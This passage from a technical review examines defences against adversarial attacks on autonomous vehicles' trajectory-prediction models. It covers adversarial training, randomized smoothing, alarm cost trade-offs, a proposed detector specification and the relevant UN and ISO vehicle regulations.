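An alarm is unnecessary if the model forecasts well despite an attack. Such a model is usually built by *adversarial training*. At each training step, an optimiser finds the small shift δ to an input x that most disturbs the model's forecast, and the model then learns to forecast correctly from x + δ.

Cao and colleagues found that the basic method worked poorly on trajectory prediction and made three changes. AgentFormer draws random numbers to produce several possible futures, and this randomness hides the gradient that the optimiser needs. They replaced the random draw with its average while searching for δ. They also trained on normal and attacked inputs together, with a penalty if an attack changed the model's internal features f too much:

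Loss = loss on x + δ + loss on x + 0.1 × ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

Finally, they used a vehicle model to generate extra training trajectories that a real car could drive. The table shows the results on AgentFormer for shifts of up to half a metre. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of trajectories that would have to be attacked before the defence reduced the average error over all traffic.

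| Defence | Normal ADE | ADE under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 m | 5.09 m | – |
| Smooth every trajectory | 2.40 m | 4.43 m | 45% |
| Smooth flagged trajectories | 2.08 m | 4.45 m | 26% |
| Basic adversarial training | 2.52 m | 3.81 m | 34% |
| Full method by Cao and colleagues | 1.91 m | 2.73 m | 2% |

The full method reduced the error under attack by 46% and raised the normal error by only 3%. On a smaller version of AgentFormer, the extra trajectories mainly protected normal accuracy. They reduced the normal ADE from 2.23 to 2.14 metres, but the ADE under attack only from 3.71 to 3.69 metres.

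A break-even share of 2% is still far above any plausible rate of attacks. But average error is a crude measure of harm, since 5 centimetres of extra error in normal traffic may never change the car's plan, while 2 metres can make it brake. Cao and colleagues also connected the model to a planner and found ten cases in which an attack on the ordinary model led to a collision. The robust model avoided all ten collisions, although the surrounding traffic followed recorded paths and could not react.

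The headline figure of 46% comes from an attack that limited only how far each position could move. Under the more realistic 2022 attack with the same half-metre limit, the full method reduced the ADE by 18%, from 2.62 to 2.14 metres. All these errors are for the best of five forecasts, so the other four could still mislead a planner.

Driven attacks pose a further problem. During training, the correct answer for a shifted input is the path that followed the original input, so the model learns to disregard sideways drifts of up to half a metre. Real lane changes begin with the same kind of drift, so a model trained this way might recognise some of them late. If lane changes are rare in the data, these delays would barely raise the average error.

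Researchers have since moved on to training the whole driving policy. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) compares several methods that train a simulated car in closed loop against adversarial traffic. The choice of training data matters too. *STEP* (2025) reports that three prediction models lost less accuracy under attack when trained on the large and varied Argoverse 2 dataset than when trained on roundabout data alone.

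### Averaging over noisy copies

*Randomized smoothing* can make an existing model more robust without retraining it. Despite the name, it is almost the opposite of smoothing a trajectory, because it adds noise to the input and averages the outputs. Schumann and colleagues tested it in March 2026 as follows:

1. Make N copies of the observed trajectory x and add different random noise ε(i) to each.
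2. Run the prediction model f on every copy.
3. Average the N forecasts.

g(x) = (1 / N) × Σ f(x + ε(i)), summed over i = 1, …, N

An attack depends on a precise pattern of shifts. The noise disrupts this pattern in most of the copies, so the average forecast should be more accurate than the forecast from the attacked trajectory alone.

They tried two kinds of noise. *Position noise* moves each recorded position independently by a typical distance σ. *Control noise* changes the car's acceleration and steering instead, and a vehicle model then computes the new positions. The amount of control noise is chosen so that the positions end up about as uncertain as with position noise. For acceleration, with H past positions at intervals of Δt, this gives a standard deviation of

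σ_a = σ × √3 / (√(H³) × Δt²)

With six positions at two frames a second and σ = 0.25 metres, the acceleration noise σ_a is about 0.12 m/s². Adding noise of the same size directly to the positions would produce false accelerations of about 2.4 m/s², so control noise gives the model trajectories that are much closer to natural driving.

The tests used Trajectron++ and ADAPT on German roundabouts and simulated left turns, with N = 20. The attacker used the future-state attack, with the displacement limited to between 0.25 and 1 metre. The table shows the ADE in metres for σ = 0.25.

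| Model and data | Noise | No attack | Attack, 0.25 m limit | Attack, 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| | Position | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| | Control, also used in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | None | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | Control | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Trajectron++, left turns | None | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| | Position | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
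| ADAPT, left turns | None | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| | Control | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

The largest gain was for Trajectron++ on roundabouts, where position noise cut the error by 72% under the smaller attack. Retraining the model with control noise cut the error by 90%. But on left turns, position noise cut Trajectron++'s error by only 4%.

Schumann and colleagues conclude that the method reduces accuracy in normal traffic marginally at most. This holds for three of the four combinations of model and data. In the fourth, Trajectron++ on roundabouts, the error in normal traffic tripled to 0.34 metres, which is still small.

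The wrong noise can make predictions much worse. Position noise nearly tripled ADAPT's normal error on roundabouts, from 0.54 to 1.50 metres. Control noise with σ = 1 metre, used without retraining, raised Trajectron++'s error under the smaller attack from 4.99 to 10.60 metres. An engineer therefore has to choose the type and amount of noise for each model, though there is no alarm threshold to set.

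The paper doesn't say whether the attacks were recomputed for the smoothed models. If they were computed for the original models, the results show only that noise disrupts attacks that weren't designed for it. An attacker who knew about the smoothing would look for a trajectory that misleads the model on average over many noisy copies. Carlini and Wagner defeated a randomised image detector in much the same way.

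Averaging can also produce a forecast that makes no sense. If ten copies lead to a left turn and ten to a right turn, the average goes straight. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) applied randomized smoothing to pedestrians' trajectories and found that taking the median at each point gave tighter bounds than taking the mean. With 100 copies, each forecast took less than a tenth of a second on one graphics card.

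### What a guarantee covers

Randomized smoothing can guarantee a limit on how far an attack moves the forecast. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and an attacker shifts the input by a total distance of at most R. Bahari and colleagues use the result that each coordinate of the median forecast must then stay between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) percentiles of the unattacked noisy forecasts, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With R = 0.1 metres and σ = 0.2 metres, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

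For the EqMotion model, smoothing raised the normal final displacement error (FDE) only from 1.12 to 1.14 metres, and the guaranteed worst-case FDE averaged 2.07 metres. But R is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, so if nine past positions all shift equally, an R of 0.1 metres allows each to move only 3.3 centimetres. The attacks on vehicles described above move positions by 25 centimetres to a metre.

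*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies larger shifts of pedestrians' trajectories. The certified radius is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level and p is the measured probability that a noisy forecast stays within a chosen distance of the true path, such as two metres on average. With σ = 0.4 metres and p = 99%, R is 0.93 metres. For shifts within this radius, the certificate guarantees only that at least half of the noisy forecasts stay within the chosen distance. The calculation also needs the pedestrian's true future path, so engineers can certify a model on recordings, but a moving car can't certify its current forecast. More noise extends the radius, but its effect on normal accuracy depends on the model. At σ = 1 metre, MemoNet's normal ADE rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres, while Trajectron++'s fell slightly.

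### Robust models compared with alarms

A robust model applies its defense immediately to every forecast. It has no detector, so it raises no false alarms, and nobody can make the car stop by triggering one. But it protects only against the kinds and sizes of change it was built for, and it may fail without warning outside that range.

A robust model also leaves no record of attacks. If an attacker follows robotaxis for a week and the model withstands every attack, the company never finds out. A detector that only writes to a log could run alongside the model to provide this record.

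Randomized smoothing might itself provide such a signal. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the planner could use the spread of the noisy forecasts as a measure of uncertainty. They have not tested this, and forecasts may also spread widely at an ordinary junction.

### When is acting worth the cost?

Let p be the probability that an alarm is a real attack, H the harm that a response avoids if it is, and C the cost of the response if it isn't. The car should act if

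p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, if p > C / (C + H). A cheap response therefore needs much less certainty than an expensive one. The table uses invented values in arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost C | Harm avoided H | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the margin | 1 | 20,000 | 0.005% |
| Slow down gently | 10 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| Brake hard | 2,000 | 60,000 | 3.2% |

At one attack per million tests, p is about 0.0003% for an alarm from the variance rule, so the car should ignore it. If someone follows the car and attacks once a minute, p rises to 1.6%. Widening the margin and slowing down are then both worthwhile, but braking hard is not. Slowing down is the better of the two, because p × H − (1 − p) × C is about 795 for slowing down and 320 for widening the margin.

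H can also be negative. If every attack fakes a lane change, hard braking is the reaction the attacker wants, and no value of p justifies it. Suppose instead that some attacks hide a lane change and the rest fake one. If braking avoids 100,000 units of harm in the first case and causes 30,000 in the second, it helps on average only if more than 23% of attacks hide a lane change.

For a driving decision, the probability that the forecast is dangerously wrong, whatever the reason, may be a better p than the probability of an attack. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) built a monitor on this principle in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*. It calculates how much a forecast error worsens the car's own plan, and raises an alarm only if the error is harmful. Harmful errors are far more common than attacks, so p is higher and a response is easier to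 justify. A company that wants to report an attacker to the police, or to block a vehicle's radio messages, still needs the probability of an attack.

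## What would a detector need before it could be installed in a car?

Before installing a detector, a company would need a written specification of what the detector must do and how to test it. The table proposes one for a robotaxi that drives in a city at up to 50 km/h with about ten other vehicles nearby. The limits in the table are judgements, and a car on a motorway would need different ones.

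| Requirement | Proposed limit | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered | Catch 95% of harmful attacks of each listed kind | Run 59 attacks of each kind without a miss |
| Inputs | Use only data the car has at that moment | Replay raw sensor recordings through the car's own software, frame by frame |
| Threshold | Set it on normal driving by the same fleet | Check the alarm rate on other cars, roads and days |
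| Computing time | 10 milliseconds a frame for all nearby vehicles | Time the slowest 1 in 10,000 frames on the car's own computer |
| Delay | Leave enough time to avoid the harm | Measure from the first altered position to the car's response |
| False alarms | One an hour for a gentle response, one per 1,000 hours for a response that passengers feel | Cover 3,000 hours of normal driving without a response that passengers feel |
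| Response | A fixed action for each alarm level | Trigger 3 million hours' worth of false alarms in simulation without a crash |
| Informed attackers | At most 5% of their attacks cause harm | Let experts who know the detector attack the whole car in closed loop |
| Changes | Recalibrate for every new prediction model, tracker or sensor | Halt an update after five strong alarms in its first 1,000 hours |

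### Attacks and inputs

Researchers usually measure an attack by the forecast error it causes, but a small error may change the car's plan while a large one leaves it unchanged. The specification could instead define an attack as harmful if it makes the car brake at least 3 m/s² harder than it otherwise would, or respond to a real lane change at least half a second later. This definition includes the false lane change from 2022, which Jiao and colleagues may have excluded from their tests.

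The detector would be tested on three kinds of attack: driving a vehicle with shifts of up to one metre in its path, sending false radio data that shift a real vehicle's reported position by up to half a metre, and placing roadside objects that distort a vehicle's lidar track. Backdoors and falsified maps would need separate tests. A detector that misses more than 5% of attacks has less than a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. PoseGuard caught every attack in 22 simulator runs, which is fewer than the 59 required.

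The specification must also state what the attacker knows about the prediction model. In a 2022 study, Zhang and colleagues computed attacks for one model and tried them on another. Attacks computed for FQA caused only 16.5% as much error in Trajectron++ as in FQA, while attacks computed for Trajectron++ kept 64.7% of their effect when used on FQA. Testing only with transferred attacks could therefore make a car look much safer than it is. The test attackers should have the car's actual model, and some should use methods such as *DTP-Attack*, which needs only the model's forecasts.

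The detector must also work on the positions that the car's own tracker produces. Guo and colleagues note that the ApolloScape trajectories, which were also used to test the variance rule, were annotated by hand. Hand-labelled positions lack some of the noise and mistaken identities in a tracker's output, so a detector may raise more false alarms in a car than it did in tests. Replaying raw recordings frame by frame would reveal this problem, as well as any reliance on future positions, for example through a filter centred on the current frame.

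### Time to respond

Suppose a car approaches another vehicle at a relative speed v, with a time T left before a collision. It needs a time t_b to apply the brakes and then slows at a rate a. It can avoid the collision by braking only if the alarm comes within

w = T − t_b − v / (2a)

The formula follows from three distances. The gap is v × T, and the car uses up v × t_b of it before the brakes take effect and another v² / (2a) while braking to match the other vehicle's speed.

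*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* found that an attack could still hide a collision course 1.2 seconds before impact. If braking begins 0.2 seconds after the alarm and slows the car at 6 m/s², the detector has 0.58 seconds to raise an alarm at a relative speed of 5 m/s, and 0.17 seconds at 10 m/s. Above 12 m/s (43 km/h), braking can't prevent the collision even if the alarm is immediate.

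A false lane change leaves even less time because the harm starts when the planner brakes, so the detector has to finish before the planner uses the forecast. In the shared-perception systems that Zhang and colleagues studied in 2026, a new frame arrives every 50 to 100 milliseconds. Prediction and planning also need part of that time, which is why the limit is 10 milliseconds.

PoseGuard took under 5 milliseconds, but it ran on a server with a data-centre graphics card. A method that needed 5 milliseconds per vehicle would take 100 milliseconds to check 20 vehicles in turn. A detector should therefore have to meet the time limit in the busiest scenes, running on the car's own computer.

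### Alarm levels and updates

The two false alarm limits let the car respond gently to weaker evidence. It might ease off the accelerator slightly at the lower alarm level and slow by 10 km/h at the higher one, but it should never brake hard because of the alarm alone. Guo and colleagues suggest a similar system with several alarm thresholds but leave it to future work.

Engineers can test each response without running the detector, by triggering false alarms at random moments in simulated traffic. Three million hours' worth of false alarms would trigger 3 million gentle responses and 3,000 stronger ones. If none caused a crash, the engineers could be 95% confident that false alarms cause fewer than one crash per million hours, at least in traffic like the simulation. For comparison, Waymo's cars were in about 13 injury crashes per million hours, assuming the same 20 mph average speed as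 earlier.

Changing the prediction model can invalidate the detector's threshold even if the traffic stays the same. On ApolloScape, Guo and Su found that 22.5% of GRIP++'s normal errors belonged to the high-error mode, compared with 42.3% of FQA's. A company that replaced GRIP++ with FQA would therefore see large errors much more often without any attack. Guo and Su's mode-aware detector adjusts its thresholds to recent errors, but it relies on a description of normal errors fitted in advance, which engineers would have to refit.

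After an update, the company can check the alarm rate quickly. At one strong alarm per 1,000 hours, the chance of five or more in the first 1,000 hours is about 0.4%. If the update has made alarms ten times as frequent, that chance is 97%. A fleet the size of Waymo's would drive 1,000 hours in under an hour and a half. These probabilities assume that alarms are independent, so several alarms about the same vehicle should count as one.

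### One scenario with four detectors

The following example uses invented scores to show how a car could combine four detectors. A self-driving car travels at 50 km/h, and another car drives slightly ahead in the next lane. An attacker sends false radio data that make the other car appear to drift towards the self-driving car's lane. From 0.5 seconds onwards, the prediction model forecasts a lane change, and the planner would brake hard.

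Each detector reports its evidence in points. One point means that a result is ten times as common in attacks as in normal driving, two points mean a hundred times, and so on. If these ratios are right, a total of S points or more occurs in at most 1 in 10^S normal tests. At 12,000 tests an hour, a threshold of about 4.1 points would limit false alarms to one an hour, and a threshold of about 7.1 would limit them to one per 1,000 hours.

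| Time | Apparent sideways shift | Motion rule | Learned score | Consistency check | Error monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.0 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 0.1 m | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 s | 0.3 m | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 s | 0.5 m | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 s | 0.5 m | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 5.2 (gentle response) |
| 2.5 s | 0.5 m | 0 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 7.3 (stronger response) |

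The *motion rule* contributes nothing because the drift is smooth. The variance of the sideways acceleration peaks at 0.24, compared with 2.25 for the driver who brakes for a red light in the earlier example.

The *learned score* compares the neighbour's recent track with the map and surrounding traffic. Drifting towards the line on an empty straight road is slightly unusual, but drivers do it often enough that the score stays at or below 1 point. The design uses only the latest score instead of adding up successive scores, because successive scores depend on mostly the same positions.

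The *consistency check* compares the position from the shared data with the position from the car's own lidar. If the difference d between them normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and an attack shifts its average to 0.5 metres, each step scores 5.4d − 1.4 points. This score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the bell curve for d under attack to the bell curve without an attack. The check adds up the scores as CUSUM does.

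The *error monitor* compares each new position with earlier forecasts for that moment. At 1.0 seconds, the neighbour is still close to where the model predicted. Earlier forecasts for 2.5 seconds put it well over the line, but even the false data place it only half a metre from its original path.

If this were a real lane change or a driven attack, the totals would differ as follows.

| Time | False radio data | Driven attack | Real lane change |
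|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 s | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 s | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.0 s | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 s | 7.3 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

In a driven attack, the neighbour really moves half a metre within its lane, so the consistency check stays at zero and the total never reaches 4.1 points. For the first second, its positions are identical to those in the real lane change. During that second, any detector that uses only the track, map and surrounding traffic must give both the same score, however well trained it is. The two tracks differ only once the driver either continues into the other lane or holds the car back.

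The design also fails its own delay requirement for false radio data. The first response comes at 2.0 seconds, 1.5 seconds after the planner would start braking. Checking consistency ten times a second could bring the response forward to about 1.4 seconds, if the measurement errors in successive frames were independent. Relying on the car's own lidar for any vehicle it measures clearly would be a better defence against this attack, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this is still difficult to do reliably without losing the shared view of hidden objects.

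### Why the scores overlap

Adding points assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely. Suppose two detectors each flag 80% of attacks and 5% of normal inputs. An alarm from one is 16 times as common under attack as on normal inputs, which is worth 1.2 points. If the detectors were independent, alarms from both would be 256 times as common under attack, which is worth 2.4 points.

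A driver who swerves around an obstacle may set off both detectors. Suppose that when the first detector raises a false alarm, the second also raises one 60% of the time, and that when the first catches an attack, the second also catches it 85% of the time. The second alarm then multiplies the evidence by only 0.85 / 0.60 ≈ 1.4. Together, the two alarms are worth just under 1.4 points. At 12,000 tests an hour, both detectors would raise a false alarm on the same test 360 times an hour, compared with 30 if their false alarms were independent.

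Engineers can allow for this by running all four detectors on the same recordings and fitting the weights jointly. They should then set the threshold on the combined score, using recordings of the fleet's normal driving. This keeps the false alarm rate correct even if the individual scores overlap, though the threshold may have to be so high that the design misses many attacks.

In the 2022 tests, the variance rule did not flag 12% of attacks and 73% of normal trajectories, so the absence of an alarm would count as −0.8 points. An attacker who drove smoothly could use these negative points to cancel evidence from other detectors. The design therefore ignores them, although this causes more false alarms at a given threshold.

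At the thresholds in the published papers, an alarm from the variance rule adds 0.5 points, one from the contrastive detector about 1.1, and one from PoseGuard at most 1.3. Even if all three fired and were independent, the total would be 2.9, short of the 4.1 needed for a gentle response. Very high detector scores could add more points, but the papers report too few results at low false positive rates to show how many.

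### Published detectors against the specification

The next table compares five published detectors with the specification. The false alarm figures assume ten nearby vehicles and, except for the mode-aware CUSUM, one test of each vehicle every three seconds.

| Requirement | Variance rule | Contrastive detector | CUSUM | Mode-aware CUSUM | PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | Driven, one method | Driven, one method | Driven, one method | Driven, one method | False shared data, one method |
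| Inputs available in time | Yes | Yes | No, needs later positions | No, needs later positions | Yes |
| Threshold from fleet data | No | No | No | No | No |
| Computing time | Not reported, probably negligible | Not reported | 4.3 ms | 5.1 ms | Under 5 ms, on a server |
| Delay | Not reported | Not reported | 1.5–4 s plus the wait for later positions | 4.1–6.2 s plus the same wait | Possible within one frame |
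| False alarms an hour | 3,240 | About 720 | Not reported for these delays | About 30 or 2,500, from conflicting figures | 600 |
| Response | Smoothing | None | None | None | None |
| Informed attacker | No | No | No | No | In part |
| Closed-loop test | No | No | No | No | 22 runs |
| Recalibration | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Adjusts thresholds only | Not tested |

None of the detectors meets the specification. PoseGuard comes closest because it can respond quickly and because Zhang and colleagues tested it in a simulator where the car reacted to the attack. But it doesn't cover driven attacks, and it missed most attacks that didn't amplify the false features.

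Researchers could easily close some of the gaps by reporting computing time and delay, testing on a tracker's output and connecting the detector to a simulated car. The false alarm rates would be harder to fix. They are hundreds or thousands of times too high even for the gentle response, except perhaps with the mode-aware CUSUM, which would still have to work much faster.

### Cars without an explicit forecast

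All five detectors assume a separate prediction model or a separate set of detected objects. Zhang and colleagues say their PoseGuard work does not cover driving systems built as a single model. They tested open-source research software, and note that commercial systems may have undisclosed defences.

A detector would still have explicit objects to check in Waymo's design, but the end-to-end models at Tesla and Wayve may contain no list of object positions.

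A company could add a separate tracker to such a car. In a driven attack, the tracker would record the other vehicle's path, and the motion rule could check it. But if an attacker alters a camera image to mislead only the driving model, the tracker may report normal motion, and the detector would then raise no alarm while the car brakes.

Engineers could also train a small network to decode forecasts from the driving model's internal features. However, the driving model may not use the decoded information. For example, the decoded forecast might show a neighbouring vehicle going straight while the model plans to brake for that vehicle's lane change. To check whether the model uses the information, engineers could alter the features until the decoded forecast changes and see whether the plan changes too. They would have to repeat this check whenever they retrained the model.

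With no forecasts to score, an error monitor could compare successive plans instead. Suppose a car plans to hold 50 km/h for three seconds, but half a second later it plans to brake to a stop at 6 m/s². Its planned position at the end of those three seconds moves back by almost 19 metres. A false lane change could cause this, but so could a child running into the road. The car must brake for the child, so the monitor can record the event or request another check but must not delay the braking.

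The definition of a harmful attack applies to both kinds of system because it depends on how the car drives, not on forecast error. Closed-loop tests also apply to both, but measures such as ADE apply to an end-to-end model only if it outputs a forecast.

### Current rules and standards

Vehicle regulations already require manufacturers to prepare for cyberattacks, but they set no limits of the kind proposed here. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from UNECE, the UN body that hosts negotiations on international vehicle rules, governs cybersecurity approval in countries that apply it. The approval authority must verify that the manufacturer has taken measures to detect and respond to possible attacks, and to log data for later investigation. The manufacturer must also continue monitoring vehicles after customers register them, and be able to find attacks in vehicle data and logs.

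A manufacturer could partly meet these duties with a detector that only writes to a log. The regulation requires a response to threats "within a reasonable timeframe", but this applies to the manufacturer's processes and doesn't require the car to react within half a second. The regulation sets no minimum detection rate or maximum number of false alarms.

It is also unclear how far the regulation covers driven attacks. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". False radio data fit this definition well, and the regulation's list of threats includes spoofed messages between vehicles. Driven attacks fit less clearly, because nobody tampers with a component or sends a message. But the manufacturer's risk assessment must consider other relevant threats and interactions with external systems, so an authority could argue that the assessment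 should include driven attacks.

Authorities test a sample of the manufacturer's security measures, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. If it rated attacks on prediction as a low risk, authorities may never test the defences against them. Checking that messages are authentic would not be enough, because the attacker in the PoseGuard study sends validly signed messages.

Three industry standards cover related work:

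- *ISO/SAE 21434* describes how companies should manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, including how to analyse threats and assess their risks.
- *ISO 21448* covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its abilities are insufficient. It excludes cybersecurity threats.
- *ISO/PAS 8800* covers safety risks from errors in a vehicle's AI components.

Judging by their published scopes, none of these standards specifically addresses manipulated inputs to trajectory prediction. The division between them is also awkward for attacks carried out by driving. If a driver swerves around a pothole and the autonomous car misjudges the movement, the error clearly falls under ISO 21448. If someone makes the same swerve on purpose, it becomes a security problem, although the sensors record the same motion and the model makes the same mistake. A company that assigns the two cases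 to different teams could overlook the weakness behind both.

Newer rules cover automated driving as a whole. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on June 24, 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They include a new UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the UN Regulation as number 185.

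The UNECE rules for fully autonomous vehicles require a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, lists virtual, track and real-world tests, followed by monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service.

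Results from the specification would fit into a safety case. A manufacturer could run adaptive attacks in simulation, have a robot-controlled car drive some of them on a track, and measure false alarms on public roads. But the summary of the technical regulation doesn't mention attacks on prediction, and a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk leaves the manufacturer to decide whether those attacks matter.

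The detailed requirements may still change. The September 2026 agenda of a UN cybersecurity task force, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), included both a review of the cybersecurity requirements in the automated driving regulation and proposals to amend Regulation No. 155 for the remote operation of automated vehicles. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 systems, which may ask a human driver to take over, and Level 4 systems, which drive without human help within set conditions.
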